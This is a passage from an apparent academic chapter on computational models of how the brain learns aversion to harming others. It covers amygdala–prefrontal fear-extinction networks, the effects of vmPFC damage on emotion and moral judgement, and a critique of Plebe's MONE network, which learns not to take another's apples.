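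Weighing and elimination should produce different behaviour. If the woman weighs the stranger's distress against the money, she should decide most slowly when the two nearly balance, and she should become steadily more likely to keep the money as the amount grows, if his distress stays the same. If she eliminates theft at the start, the amount should affect neither her speed nor her choice. Life-and-death dilemmas are a poor test because both options involve serious harm, so people have to weigh something. An experiment would need to set harm to another person against an ordinary gain and vary the gain over a wide range.

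## How the prefrontal cortex regulates learned emotion

Modellers also use the prefrontal cortex to explain how a learned aversion can be strong in one place and almost absent in another. Suppose a boy has learned that shoving people makes them cry, then joins a rugby team whose players don't mind being shoved. He needs to lose the aversion on the pitch but keep it in the school corridor.

The brain is usually thought to keep a learned association and suppress its expression when the context calls for it, as the orbitofrontal unit does in Morén and Balkenius's network. Relapse after extinction is the main evidence. According to *Neural circuits for the adaptive regulation of fear and extinction memory*, an extinguished fear can come back in a different place (renewal), after a new shock (reinstatement) or with time (spontaneous recovery). Orsini, Yan and Maren (2013), in *Ensemble coding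 of context-dependent fear memory in the amygdala*, note that fear stays low in the place where extinction happened but returns in any other. If aversion to hurting people works like a rat's fear of a tone, it could also return after extinction, but the circuit models simulate only fear.

### Two groups of neurons that compete

*Context-Dependent Encoding of Fear and Extinction Memories in a Large-Scale Network Model* (Vlachos, Herry and colleagues, 2011) builds on Herry's earlier recordings of "fear neurons" and "extinction neurons" in the basal nucleus, part of the basolateral amygdala. The animals had learned to fear a tone in one place and undergone extinction in another. When they returned to the first place, the fear neurons became active again.

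In the model, the two groups start out identical except that one receives a signal for the first place and the other a signal for the second. These context signals come from the hippocampus, directly or through the medial prefrontal cortex. Both groups also receive the tone, and each inhibits the other.

If a neuron receives the tone and its context signal within about 100 milliseconds of each other, both connections get stronger. If it receives only one of them, the connections get weaker. The changes shrink as a weight approaches its upper or lower limit. With limits of 0 and 1, a simplified version of the rule for the tone's weight is

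w ← w + a(1 − w), if the tone and the context signal arrive together

w ← w − bw, if the tone arrives alone

This resembles Hebbian learning, except that the receiving neuron doesn't have to fire. It is enough that its two inputs coincide.

In an invented example of how the rule produces renewal, a is 0.3, b is 0.02 and both tone weights start at 0.1. Five pairings of tone and shock in the first place raise the tone's weight on the fear neurons to 0.85. Three tones without shocks in the second place lower that weight only to 0.80, but they raise the weight on the extinction neurons from 0.09 to 0.69. Now assume that a context signal adds a fixed 0.5 to the group that receives it, and that the group with the larger total suppresses the other.

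| Where the tone is played | Fear vs extinction input after 3 tones without shock | After 15 tones without shock |
|---|---|---|
| Place of conditioning | 1.30 vs 0.69 | 1.13 vs 1.00 |
| Place of extinction | 0.80 vs 1.19 | 0.63 vs 1.50 |
| A new place | 0.80 vs 0.69 | 0.63 vs 1.00 |

In full simulations by Vlachos and colleagues, fear returns after three extinction tones in the place of conditioning and, more weakly, in a new place. After 15 tones, it returns only slightly in the place of conditioning and not at all in the new place. They report that this pattern agrees with experiments on very long extinction training. Moving the animal immediately changes which group of neurons dominates because it changes the inputs, not the connection weights.

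The full network has 3,400 excitatory and 600 inhibitory neurons, about a tenth of the number in a rat's basal nucleus. Each context signal reaches 20% of the excitatory neurons. Over five tones with shock and six without, the activity of each group changed gradually as more neurons became active, but single neurons switched abruptly from silence to one or two spikes per tone. When the two context signals overlapped, some neurons responded during both conditioning and extinction, as some real neurons did in Herry's experiments.

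Vlachos and colleagues also removed the context signals from their model. When they did this after conditioning, no extinction neurons emerged and the fear neurons stayed active, which suggests that damage to the hippocampus or prefrontal cortex at that stage should impair extinction. When they removed the signals after extinction, both groups of neurons were weakly active, so they suggest that damage then may impair renewal. They also predict that tone and context signals converge on the same neurons, and that extinction is easier when it happens in a place less like the one used for conditioning.

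Blocking inhibition gave a less clear prediction. Both groups became more active, and activity rose more in the extinction neurons. Suppose activity goes from 1 to 3 in the fear neurons and from 4 to 8 in the extinction neurons. The difference between them grows from 3 to 5, but the ratio of extinction to fear activity falls from 4 to about 2.7. The animal might become less afraid if the central nucleus responds to the difference, or more afraid if it responds to the ratio.

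More basically, nothing in the model represents the shock as bad. The tone and the shock arrive as the same kind of input, so the "fear" neurons are just the ones tied to the place where shocks occurred. The network would learn the same way if the first place had been safe and the second dangerous. The central nucleus, which Vlachos and colleagues didn't model, would have to distinguish which group of neurons signals danger. They also acknowledge that the model can't explain extinction in the same place as conditioning, because the same neurons would be active both times. The later paper *Learning, sleep replay and consolidation of contextual fear memories* solves this with a model in which extinction gradually recruits separate cells that inhibit fear.

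Evidence about the basal nucleus is mixed. Lee, An and Choi (2021), in *Longitudinal recordings of single units in the basal amygdala during fear conditioning*, recorded neurons over three days and found both of Herry's groups, but also neurons that developed inhibitory responses to the tone. Vlachos and colleagues cite an experiment in which temporarily inactivating the basal nucleus with a drug blocked extinction. However, *Emotional Perseveration*, a review that includes new experiments, reports that lesions of the basal nucleus don't affect extinction. Other cells may take over after permanent damage, but if so, extinction doesn't strictly need the competition the model describes.

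### Two error signals

In Vlachos's network, the prefrontal cortex is only one possible source of the context signal. *A model of amygdala-hippocampal-prefrontal interaction in fear conditioning and extinction in animals* (Moustafa, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2013) gives the vmPFC a more specific role. In this model, the central nucleus of the amygdala learns responses such as freezing and a change in heart rate. The basolateral amygdala sends the central nucleus a positive prediction error when the outcome is worse than expected, and the vmPFC sends a negative one when an expected shock doesn't come. The negative signal passes through the intercalated cells, which are inhibitory neurons inside the amygdala.

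The delta rule, split in two, gives the basic idea:

V ← V + α[r − V]₊ − β[V − r]₊

Here V is the expected shock, and the brackets work as in Morén's network. The α term stands for the basolateral amygdala and the β term for the vmPFC. If V is 0.9 and β is 0.2, five tones without a shock reduce V to 0.29. If damage to the vmPFC reduces β to zero, V stays at 0.9 however many such tones the animal hears.

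This equation alone would erase the association in every context. In the model, the hippocampus prevents that by sending context information to both the basolateral amygdala and the vmPFC. Moustafa and colleagues report that the model reproduces the learning, extinction and relearning of fear, and the effects of context. Simulated damage to the vmPFC impairs extinction, and simulated damage to the hippocampus impairs extinction in a different place from the original training. Both results match lesion studies in animals, although the vmPFC result follows almost directly from making that region the source of the negative error. The model also predicts how the number of training trials affects conditioning.

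The prefrontal cortex could reduce learned fear by sending the amygdala an error signal that drives extinction learning, or by suppressing the amygdala's fear neurons directly. Damaging it after extinction could distinguish these roles, because the fear should return only if the region was suppressing those neurons. In *Uncertainty-Dependent Extinction of Fear Memory in an Amygdala-mPFC Neural Circuit Model*, Li, Nakae and colleagues (2016) extended their own model to explain a finding that the ventral medial prefrontal cortex is needed to consolidate an extinction memory but not to retrieve it. This finding favours the error-signal role, but it doesn't rule out Vlachos's network, which could still get its context signal from the hippocampus.

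Li and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why fear takes longer to extinguish if the shock had followed only some of the tones. Their model has fear neurons that predict net danger, extinction neurons that predict net safety, and persistent neurons that predict how strong the shock will be. If moral aversions work the same way, a boy whose shoves upset only some of his victims might find it harder to become comfortable with shoving on the sports pitch than a boy whose victims always cried.

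Mattera, Pagani and Baldassarre (2020), in *A Computational Model Integrating Multiple Phenomena on Cued Fear Conditioning*, use a single network of the amygdala and medial prefrontal cortex to account for 25 experiments. Nguyen, Koukoutselos and colleagues, in *Fear extinction relies on ventral hippocampal safety codes shaped by the amygdala*, manipulated signals from the basolateral amygdala to the hippocampus during extinction. They conclude that the amygdala helps shape the hippocampal safety signals. Vlachos's network, by contrast, takes the context signal as given.

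We should also be careful about applying these models to people. Hennings (2021), in *Neural reinstatement reveals divided organization of fear and extinction memories*, calls the brain-imaging evidence for the vmPFC's role in human extinction "surprisingly scant". Battaglia, Garofalo and colleagues (2020), in *Revaluing the Role of vmPFC in the Acquisition of Pavlovian Threat Conditioning*, cite scans showing that the region is active while people are first learning about a threat. We would expect little activity at that stage if the region only reduced fear.

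### Changing what a cry means

Extinction works only if the bad outcome stops. It can't help a nurse who vaccinates children, because the children keep crying. But she can remind herself that a moment of pain will protect them from disease. Psychologists call this reappraisal. It can work the first time she tries it. She still expects to hear the cry, but it means something different to her. Reappraisal can also make cruelty easier, as when a bully tells himself that his victim deserved it.

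Extinction and deliberate regulation may depend on some of the same circuitry. *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for the Regulation of Amygdala Activity* cites scans in which the vmPFC was more active when the amygdala was less active, both during extinction and when people tried to suppress negative emotion. But deliberate regulation also involves other parts of the frontal lobe. In *Prefrontal-amygdala emotion regulation and depression in multiple sclerosis*, patients had less activity in the right amygdala and more in the left middle frontal gyrus, on the outer surface of the brain, when they tried to regulate a negative emotion. Those who also had depression were less able to lower activity in the left amygdala.

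Vlachos's and Moustafa's models cover only extinction. Treating the nurse's thought as another context in Vlachos's network might not capture reappraisal, because the network needs several trials in a new context before the extinction neurons dominate, while the thought may calm her at the first cry. A model of reappraisal would need to infer what a new situation means before having any experience of it.

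### What vmPFC damage does in adults

Schneider and Koenigs (2017) list tumours, burst aneurysms, strokes and head injuries as the usual causes of vmPFC damage. The damage typically covers both the orbital and the medial surface of the frontal lobe. It also tends to affect nearby white matter, and Buades Rotger (2021) says this hinders communication with the amygdala. A patient's symptoms may therefore come partly from damaged connections.

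Motzkin and colleagues tested whether the human vmPFC restrains the amygdala. They scanned four patients who had vmPFC damage on both sides after surgery for large tumours, along with 19 healthy adults, while they looked at 32 unpleasant and 32 neutral pictures. Unpleasant pictures raised the signal in the right amygdala by 0.18% in the patients and 0.08% in the healthy group. The difference held when the researchers compared the patients with only the ten healthy people closest to them in age and sex. Eight other brain regions that normally respond to unpleasant pictures showed no consistent difference between the groups.

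This is some of the most direct human evidence that the vmPFC restrains the amygdala, but it comes from only four patients. The left amygdala showed no reliable difference (0.13% and 0.10%), perhaps because all four had slightly more damage on the right. The experiment didn't involve extinction, so it doesn't show that the vmPFC restrains learned fears.

The patients were no more upset than the healthy group, despite their more active amygdalas. They rated the pictures similarly, and their bodies reacted less. Heart rate normally drops briefly when someone sees an unpleasant picture, but it fell by only 0.5 beats per minute in the patients, compared with 1.3 in healthy people. The drop also looked smaller for neutral pictures, though not significantly, so the patients may have been paying less attention to pictures in general. Even more surprisingly, Motzkin and colleagues cite *Focal brain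 damage protects against post-traumatic stress disorder in combat veterans* (Koenigs, Huey and colleagues, 2007) as evidence that vmPFC damage makes the disorder less likely. The disorder is associated with low vmPFC activity and high amygdala activity, which suggests that losing the vmPFC should make it more likely.

These patients' moral judgement also changes. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* (Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler, 2012) cites three studies, including a 2007 study by Michael Koenigs and others, as evidence that the patients are more approving of harming one person to save several. It also describes an experiment by Moretto and colleagues that measured skin conductance, which rises when emotion makes people sweat slightly. Healthy people with stronger responses to such dilemmas were less likely to endorse the harm. The patients showed no such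 response before they endorsed it.

### A lost signal, a lost brake or bad weighing

Damage to the vmPFC could change moral judgement in at least three ways. It might stop an emotional signal from influencing the judgement, as Shenhav and Greene suggest. It might remove the regulation of emotion, the role Hu and Jiang emphasise. Or it might leave both intact and make the weighing of values less accurate.

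A small calculation shows that these explanations predict different patterns. Suppose that saving five lives is worth +1.0, that pushing a man off a footbridge to save them carries an aversion of −1.2, and that diverting a trolley towards him with a switch carries only −0.6. The formula for choice probabilities from earlier, with a β of 5, then gives the chance that someone approves of each act:

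| Effect of the damage | Approves of pushing | Approves of the switch |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 27% | 88% |
| Lost signal (aversion halved) | 88% | 97% |
| Lost regulation (aversion up by half) | 2% | 62% |
| Less accurate weighing (β falls to 1) | 45% | 60% |

A lost signal makes both pushing and using the switch more acceptable to the patient, while lost regulation makes both less acceptable. Less accurate weighing moves both approval rates towards 50%, so the patient approves of pushing more often but of using the switch less often. Researchers can therefore distinguish a lost signal from less accurate weighing by including dilemmas in which most healthy people already approve of the harm.

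The lost-signal account best fits the moral judgements and the missing skin responses. The bad-weighing account might explain the judgements, but not the missing skin responses. The lost-regulation account predicts the overactive amygdala that Motzkin and colleagues found, but it predicts the wrong direction for the moral judgements. It also fits poorly with Buades Rotger's finding that vmPFC damage removes a default tendency to respond to social signals with avoidance, because a patient with an unrestrained amygdala should avoid more.

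Perhaps the vmPFC both restrains the amygdala and carries emotional information to the rest of the brain. Damage would then leave the amygdala more active but less able to influence judgements. However, the amygdala has its own connections to the brain areas that control heart rate and other bodily responses, so an overactive amygdala should still have produced stronger reactions. Motzkin and colleagues suggest that the vmPFC may act on these responses more directly, or contribute to self-awareness. The present evidence comes from different people doing different tasks, so researchers could test these explanations by measuring amygdala activity, skin conductance and moral judgements in the same patients.

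Frontal regions other than the vmPFC may also help regulate emotion. In *Converging Prefronto-Insula-Amygdala Pathways in Negative Emotion Regulation in Marmoset Monkeys*, lesions of the front part of the orbitofrontal cortex or of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex disrupted activity in the amygdala and insula during fear conditioning and extinction. If these regions are intact in a patient with vmPFC damage, they could keep a more reactive amygdala from causing more distress.

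### Distress that leads people to walk away

Emotion regulation matters for care because a person who finds another's pain unbearable, a reaction psychologists call personal distress, may leave instead of helping. According to *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations*, people who feel emotions intensely, especially negative ones, are prone to personal distress, while people who regulate their emotions well tend to feel more concern for others and treat them better.

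Suppose a man sees a cyclist fall and cry out. Let d be the relief he gets when his own distress ends, and c the value he places on the cyclist's recovery. Helping costs him 0.4 in effort, and walking away costs him 0.1. If both would end his distress, then

V(help) = d + c − 0.4

V(leave) = d − 0.1

He gets the same relief whether he helps or ignores the cyclist, so he helps only if c is greater than 0.3, however distressed he is. More distress can make a difference if he has to wait beside the cyclist for a bus, because ignoring the cyclist then brings no relief. If ignoring has a value of zero, he helps whenever d + c is greater than 0.4.

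Any account of care that relies only on avoiding distress has trouble explaining why a learner would help rather than leave. A learner that dislikes crying has a reason not to hit anyone, but when someone else has caused the crying, leaving the room may relieve its distress as well as helping would. It has to value helping more than leaving, and distress alone doesn't guarantee that.

If regulation only lowers d, it won't make the man more likely to help when he can easily leave, and it may make him less likely to help when he can't. To make him more likely to help in both cases, regulation has to increase c as well, perhaps by leaving him calm enough to think about the cyclist. The link between regulation and concern doesn't show that this happens, because people who regulate well may also differ in other ways, such as having had kinder parents.

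The patients with vmPFC damage don't provide much support either. Motzkin and colleagues describe blunted emotion and a lack of empathy after such damage, but if the vmPFC were the main region that restrained distress at other people's pain, losing it should leave patients overwhelmed by that pain. Researchers could test the idea better by teaching half of a group of healthy participants to reappraise a stranger's distress, then varying how easily everyone can leave. If reappraisal increases concern enough to outweigh the reduction in their own distress, the trained participants should help more in both conditions. If it only reduces their own distress, they should help no more than the others when leaving is easy, and less when it is hard.

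## A complete network that learns not to steal

MONE (MOral Neural Engine) both learns and makes choices, unlike Morén's network, which only learns fears, and the equations fitted to moral dilemmas, which describe choices without learning. In *A Neural Model of Moral Decisions*, Plebe (2014) built MONE by joining simulated versions of the OFC, ventral striatum, amygdala and vmPFC into one network, and trained it to collect apples except those that belong to someone else.

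Plebe, of the University of Messina, wrote that nobody had yet built a neural model of morality, though Colombo (2013), in *Two neurocomputational building blocks of social norm compliance*, had already outlined how Bayesian and reinforcement learning systems in the brain might make people comply with norms. Colombo's outline was the beginning of a framework rather than a trainable network. Networks for emotional decisions also existed, such as GAGE, which attaches remembered feelings to options, and ANDREA, which reproduces people's greater sensitivity to losses than to gains, but neither dealt with a moral problem.

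Plebe starts from neo-sentimentalism, the view, rooted in David Hume's work, that moral properties depend essentially on emotions. On this view, thinking that stealing is wrong means being disposed to feel a certain emotion about it. If that's right, a network that acquires a lasting negative response to stealing has acquired something moral, even if it can't state a principle. Readers who reject neo-sentimentalism will find his conclusions much less convincing.

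### Apples, crosses and an unhappy owner

The network receives a small picture of one object, either an apple or a neutral plus-shaped cross. It also receives a taste signal, a grid of four numbers in which the ratio of the upper row to the lower row indicates how pleasant the taste is. At the start of training, the network does not associate the apple's appearance with food.

Apples in the bottom right quarter of the picture belong to another member of the group. When the network deals with one of these, a second picture follows, a simple drawing of a face that is both sad and angry. The face is the only punishment, and the network receives no instruction about property.

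This world is very simple, but it is richer than those of the earlier networks. ANDREA, for example, receives a single number, positive for a gain and negative for a loss, so the modeller has already decided what is good and bad. MONE has to connect the look of an apple with its taste, and one part of the picture with somebody's face.

### From the retina to the vmPFC

The network consists of six layers, each a square sheet of units:

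| Layer | Units | Inputs from outside the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the relay from eye to cortex | 24 × 24 | The picture |
| Primary visual cortex (V1) | 22 × 22 | LGN |
| OFC | 16 × 16 | V1, taste, ventral striatum, the delayed picture |
| Ventral striatum | 8 × 8 | OFC, taste |
| Amygdala | 8 × 8 | OFC, the delayed picture |
| vmPFC | 12 × 12 | OFC, amygdala |

The "delayed picture" is the second one, in which the face may appear. It reaches the amygdala and OFC directly from the LGN, without passing through V1.

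Each LGN unit compares a small spot of the picture with its surroundings, then adjusts the result for local contrast. Each V1 unit's threshold rises when the unit has recently been more active than a target level and falls when it has been less active. This helps the layer develop a stable map of positions and edges.

In the other layers, a unit's activity x follows the equation

x ← f(γ_A·Σav + γ_E·Σex′ − γ_H·Σhx′)

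Here v is the activity that arrives from another layer, x′ is the previous activity of nearby units in the same layer, and a, e and h are connection weights. The three γs are fixed gains that set how much each kind of input counts. A unit with several input layers has one γ_A term for each. The function f is roughly S-shaped, which keeps activity between a minimum and a maximum. The network repeats the calculation about ten times for each picture, while neighbouring units excite and inhibit one another.

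All the weights change by a Hebbian rule with a correction:

a ← (a + η·x·v) / ‖a + η·x·v‖

The numerator is ordinary Hebbian learning with learning rate η. The denominator is the sum of the new weights, so dividing by it keeps the total at 1. Suppose a unit has two inputs with weights of 0.5 each, η is 0.2, and the unit and its first input are fully active while the second input is inactive. The weights become 0.7 and 0.5, and dividing by 1.2 gives 0.58 and 0.42. The second connection weakens even though its input was inactive. Dividing by the sum prevents the runaway growth of plain Hebbian learning and makes the inputs compete for a fixed total weight.

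The learning rule contains no prediction error. Plebe calls the process "implicit reinforcement learning" because reward enters as a taste rather than as a separate teaching signal. The sight of an apple and its taste activate the OFC together, and both the OFC and the taste signal drive the ventral striatum, which feeds back to the OFC. As these connections strengthen, the sight of an apple should come to activate the loop more than the sight of a cross does. Plebe admits that the model's ventral striatum is crudely simplified and leaves out connections with dopamine cells.

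The amygdala learns about the face in the same way that the striatum learns about taste. Its units receive the OFC's response to the object with a gain of 0.6 and the delayed picture with a gain of 0.3, and Hebbian learning connects the two. Its output then enters the vmPFC with a gain of −0.5, which makes the amygdala's signal negative.

The OFC's gain onto the vmPFC is 2.0, four times the amygdala's 0.5. Since the weights add up to 1, and if activity can't exceed 1, the amygdala can reduce a vmPFC unit's input by at most 0.5, while the OFC can add up to 2.0. For example, an OFC input of 0.4 contributes 0.8, and an amygdala input of 0.8 reduces this to 0.4. So the amygdala may not be able to silence the vmPFC's response to an apple by itself. But vmPFC units also inhibit their neighbours strongly, with a gain of 1.7, so weakening one group slightly may be enough to let another win.

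### How a pattern becomes a decision

The model has no arm and no unit that represents "grasp", so Plebe reads the network's decisions from the pattern of activity across the 144 units of the vmPFC.

Plebe sorts the situations into three classes, which are a free apple, a forbidden apple and a neutral object. To score a vmPFC unit for a class, he subtracts its average activity in the other two classes from its average activity in that class, then divides the difference by a measure of how much the unit's activity varies. The score resembles the t-statistic used to compare two groups. The highest-scoring units, about a tenth of the layer, form the code for that class, which would be some 14 units.

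When a picture arrives, he adds up the activity of each group, giving slightly less weight to each unit further down the ranking:

total = α·x₁ + α²·x₂ + α³·x₃ + …

The constant α is a little below 1. The network selects the class with the largest total, and a fixed table converts that class into a decision. The decision is "collect and eat" for a free apple and "ignore" for a forbidden apple or a neutral object.

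In an invented example, each group has three units and α is 0.9. The "free apple" units have activities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which give a weighted total of 0.50. The "forbidden apple" units have activities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, which give 1.72. The "neutral object" units total only 0.32. The "forbidden apple" group has the highest total, so the network leaves the apple alone.

### Two stages of training

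Training begins with the visual system. V1 receives elongated patterns until its units respond most strongly to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do.

In the first main stage, the network learns what is good to eat. Apples and crosses appear in all positions, together with their taste. The OFC, ventral striatum and vmPFC change their weights, while the amygdala takes no part. The network chooses to grasp the apple 60% of the time after 5,000 rounds of training and 90% of the time by the end of the stage. By then, it chooses to grasp the cross less than 5% of the time.

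The second stage also involves the amygdala, and the face begins to appear after apples in the forbidden quarter. By the end, the network grasps fewer than 1% of the forbidden apples but still grasps more than 90% of the free ones, so it hasn't simply learned to avoid apples in general. Plebe concludes that the network has learned a moral rule, "an imperative inhibition to perform certain actions".

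These are clear results for such a small network, but they would be easier to judge with more detail. Plebe doesn't report how much the figures varied between training runs, or whether he tested the code on pictures other than those he used to choose the units. He also doesn't say whether the taste and the face were absent when he measured the decisions. If the face was present, the low rate of theft could be the amygdala's direct reaction to an angry owner rather than a prediction of one.

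### The 2015 article and a version with words

*Neurocomputational model of moral behaviour* (Plebe, 2015), published in *Biological Cybernetics*, presents MONE. It assigns moral cognition to the same four regions and again deals only with the theft of food, but its emphasis is slightly different. The conference paper describes the owner's face as sad and angry, and mentions guilt only in its closing remarks. The article's summary describes theft as a transgression that typically elicits guilt, which the network learns from the victim's angry expressions. The summary leaves out the sadness, which matters for whether the network learns anything like care.

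A successor to MONE with language appears in a chapter on moral language in Plebe and De La Cruz's *Neurosemantics* (2016), a book about how neural circuits could carry the meanings of words. *Toward a Neurosemantics of Moral Terms* (De La Cruz, 2016) describes two models in that chapter. The first has no language and, like MONE, learns the emotional side of evaluating actions. The second combines the first model's moral areas with an auditory pathway that processes speech, and simulates how moral terms acquire their meaning.

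If the second model learns by the same Hebbian rule, a word such as "wrong" would come to stand for whatever pattern the moral areas produce when the network receives the word as input. The word's meaning would then be moral only to the extent that this pattern is a moral response.

### What the network may have learned instead

Plebe expects his model to make only a small contribution to moral science, since it covers a single temptation and omits brain regions that probably matter, such as the cingulate cortex and hippocampus. He chose theft of food partly because researchers already know a good deal about how taste and faces reach the OFC and amygdala. The equations give reasons, which he doesn't discuss, to doubt that the network learned a moral rule at all.

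The network may never learn about stealing. Plebe describes the face in his introduction as a response to a violation, and in his account of the second stage he mentions an owner who reacts when his fruit has been grasped. But in the sentence just before he mentions the owner, he writes that the face appears whenever an apple appears in the bottom right quarter. If he ran the simulation that way, the owner would get upset even if the network left the apple alone, and the network would be learning that apples in one corner go with unhappy faces.

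Even if the face appeared only after a grasp, the network couldn't represent the connection between the two, because none of its equations has an input for what the network has just done. The amygdala receives the object and the face, but not the act. In Blair's theory, the thought of hitting someone acquires the bad value, but MONE has no equivalent for grasping.

Recognising a situation can look a lot like judging an act. *MoralNet* (Lauer, Müller and Hopp, 2025) describes a network trained to sort pictures into ten moral categories from their visual features, a task that requires no representation of the network's own conduct. By contrast, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an artificial agent that learns from a "moral judge", which responds to the action the agent took in a given state. If the action broke an obligation,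 the judge names the obligation and the fact that gave rise to it. In one example, somebody has fallen into the water, and the judge treats moving down as the next step towards a rescue. This correction gives the agent information about what it did wrong and why, which the face in MONE does not give its network.

Another problem is that MONE's forbidden area is a quarter of the picture, not a place in the world. If an animal looked slightly to the right, the owner's apple would move towards the middle of its view and might then count as free to take. This is one reason the lack of a hippocampus matters, since a hippocampus could represent where the apple is rather than where it falls on the retina.

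### Who decides not to steal?

I think the step from pattern to decision is the weakest part of the case for the model. The network only produces different vmPFC responses to free apples, forbidden apples and crosses, and the action for each comes from Plebe's table.

If he had written "collect" next to the forbidden apple, the network would have stolen more than 99% of the time with the same weights.

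The decision also doesn't depend on the amygdala's signal being negative. To read "forbidden apple", Plebe needs some vmPFC units that are more active for forbidden apples than for anything else, and a gain of +0.5 could produce such units just as well as −0.5. The amygdala might not be necessary either, since each OFC unit responds to a limited part of the visual map and the OFC could pass on the apple's position. Grasping of forbidden apples fell during the second stage, so position alone probably wasn't enough at first, but the proper test would be to compare this network with one that has no amygdala.

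A fairer test would use only the codes from the first stage, when the network learned that apples are worth grasping and crosses aren't. After moral training, its response to a forbidden apple should look less like its response to a free apple and more like its response to a cross. The modeller would then have no separate "forbidden" class to label, and the network would have to reject the apple the same way it rejects anything else not worth grasping.

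### Anger, care and guilt

MONE can't distinguish a child who leaves an apple alone because the owner will shout at her from one who doesn't want the owner to go hungry. Its single facial expression combines sadness and anger, which Blair assigns to separate learning systems. By his account, an angry face alone would teach something closer to a classroom rule.

Nothing in the equations makes either emotion unpleasant. The amygdala receives the face as a pattern of light and dark, and the fixed minus sign on its output makes that pattern a deterrent. Unless Plebe gave the amygdala a built-in preference that he doesn't describe, a smiling face or a picture of an unrelated object should deter the network just as well. Morén admitted that the reinforcer in his network had no source. In MONE the reinforcer comes from a face, but Plebe doesn't explain why the face is bad.

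Guilt also requires a record of one's own actions, which MONE doesn't keep. Responsibility comes in degrees too, and the Liu Chao Lab found that the best model of how people compensate a victim divides the harm by the number of people responsible. MONE has only one possible thief and no way to represent her.

*Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* describes a model with almost the opposite strengths. It treats guilt as a counter that goes up with each offence. Once the count passes a threshold, the agent has to apologise and punish itself, which lowers its payoff. In simulated populations playing a repeated game of cooperation, agents who did this regardless of how their partners handled guilt lost out to agents who felt none. The counter records who did what, which MONE can't do. But the modellers decide in advance what counts as an offence, whereas MONE has to learn which apples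 cause trouble.

### A bad feeling or a rule

*The Wrong and the Bad* distinguishes two kinds of mental representation. A value representation marks an action as good or bad, as when an animal treats touching a certain wire as bad. A rule representation can include abstract concepts such as harm, knowledge and what is impermissible. The chapter argues that value representations can't adequately explain moral judgement. By this standard, MONE has a value representation but no rule, because it treats the owner's corner as the animal treats the wire.

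Churchland (2015), in *Rules*, doubts that people store their moral knowledge as rules, partly because he thinks no living creature could search all its rules, find the relevant ones and apply them in real time. He looks to neural models for an alternative. His view helps Plebe answer the complaint that MONE contains no explicit principle, but it doesn't show that the network has moral knowledge of any other kind. Someone with moral skill can deal with new cases, but Plebe tested the network on the same apple and forbidden quarter that he used in training.

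A simple check would be to add a second fruit. The network would learn in the first stage that pears taste good, but the face would then follow only apples. If the network also left the owner's pears alone, it would have learned something broader than a pairing of one picture with a face. This result would prove little if the pears looked like apples.

Plebe could test whether the inhibition is an "imperative" by putting increasingly tasty fruits in the owner's corner. If theft rises with taste, the inhibition is weighed against other factors and is not the absolute constraint that Cushman describes. This is the more likely result because the OFC has a larger gain onto the vmPFC.

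### Simulations that could decide

The most obvious experiment is to train one copy of the network with a sad face and another with an angry one. In the current version of MONE, both copies should learn equally well, which would confirm that the emotion doesn't affect learning. The comparison would be interesting only if the model's amygdala had separate channels for distress and anger, each with its own inborn response.

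With those channels, a test that includes unobserved thefts could distinguish care from fear. The owner would be visible in half the pictures. If he is watching, a theft brings an angry face at once, but if he is away, it brings only a sad face later, when he finds the apple gone. A network that has learned to avoid anger should steal when the owner is away, while one that has learned to avoid causing sadness should leave the apple in both cases. The network would also need an input for its own act and some memory to connect the act with the later face. Otherwise, it would again learn only which pictures go with which faces.

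One could test whether the network can unlearn the prohibition by having the owner give his apples away, so that the face never appears again. A simplified calculation considers a single amygdala unit with two inputs from the OFC, one active for an apple in the owner's corner and one for an apple elsewhere. It uses Plebe's gains and an invented learning rate of 0.2, and it ignores neighbouring units. In each round, one apple appears in each place.

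| Stage | Weight for the owner's corner | Amygdala response to an apple there, without the face |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| After 10 rounds with the face | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| After 10 more rounds, no face | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| After 10 apples in the corner only, no face | 0.88 | 0.53 |

The last two rows start from the weight of 0.70. Without the face, every apple multiplies the weight of its own input by 1.12 before the total of the weights returns to 1. When apples appear equally often in both places, the two weights grow by the same factor and the aversion does not change. When they appear only in the owner's corner, the aversion grows, even though nobody minds any more. With the same learning rate, the delta rule would reduce an expectation of 0.70 to 0.08 after ten harmless apples.

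Competition between units might change this result, so the full network is worth running. If the result holds, MONE is more rigid than Morén's network, which never forgets a fear but can learn to suppress it. People seem to be more flexible. In *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*, participants chose between money for themselves and electric shocks for somebody else, and a model that kept separate expectations for the two outcomes described their choices better than one that combined them. Such a learner can stop expecting harm without relearning what the money is worth.

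Finally, someone should remove the amygdala layer from one copy of the network before moral training and from another copy afterwards. If the prohibition depends on the amygdala, the first copy should never learn to leave the owner's apples alone, and the second should go back to taking them about 90% of the time. If the second copy still refrains, some of what it learned must be stored in the OFC or vmPFC, which is possible because the OFC also receives the picture of the face.

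The modeller would have to use the first-stage codes for "worth grasping" and "not worth grasping" throughout. If he chose new vmPFC units after each lesion, he might find some that respond to the bottom right corner, label them "forbidden", and wrongly report that a network with no amygdala had learned not to steal.

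## How adults learn and weigh harm to others

MONE learned a single prohibition and may be unable to unlearn it, whereas adults keep learning which of their acts hurt people. Researchers have studied this learning by giving adults choices that lead to electric shocks for a stranger. Much of this research uses the distinction between model-free and model-based learning, which may also explain a puzzle about moral judgement. Most people would flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one, but few would push a man off a footbridge to stop it, although both acts would kill one person and save five.

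### Two ways to value an act

A model-free learner stores one value, Q, for each act in each kind of situation, and updates it with the delta rule:

Q_MF(a) ← Q_MF(a) + α(r − Q_MF(a))

Here a is the act, r is the outcome and α is the learning rate. A model-based learner instead works out the act's value from its possible results:

Q_MB(a) = Σ P(s|a)·V(s)

P(s|a) is the probability that act a leads to result s, V(s) is the value of that result, and Σ means the sum over all possible results.

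Suppose a man has learned not to slap his friend on the back because she has a sore shoulder, and the act has a value of −0.8 for him. Then she tells him it has healed. Only a model-based learner can stop being reluctant at once, as with the boy whose sister no longer wants her toy. A model-free learner has to discover the change by slapping her. With an α of 0.2, the value rises to −0.64 after one harmless slap and to −0.26 after five.

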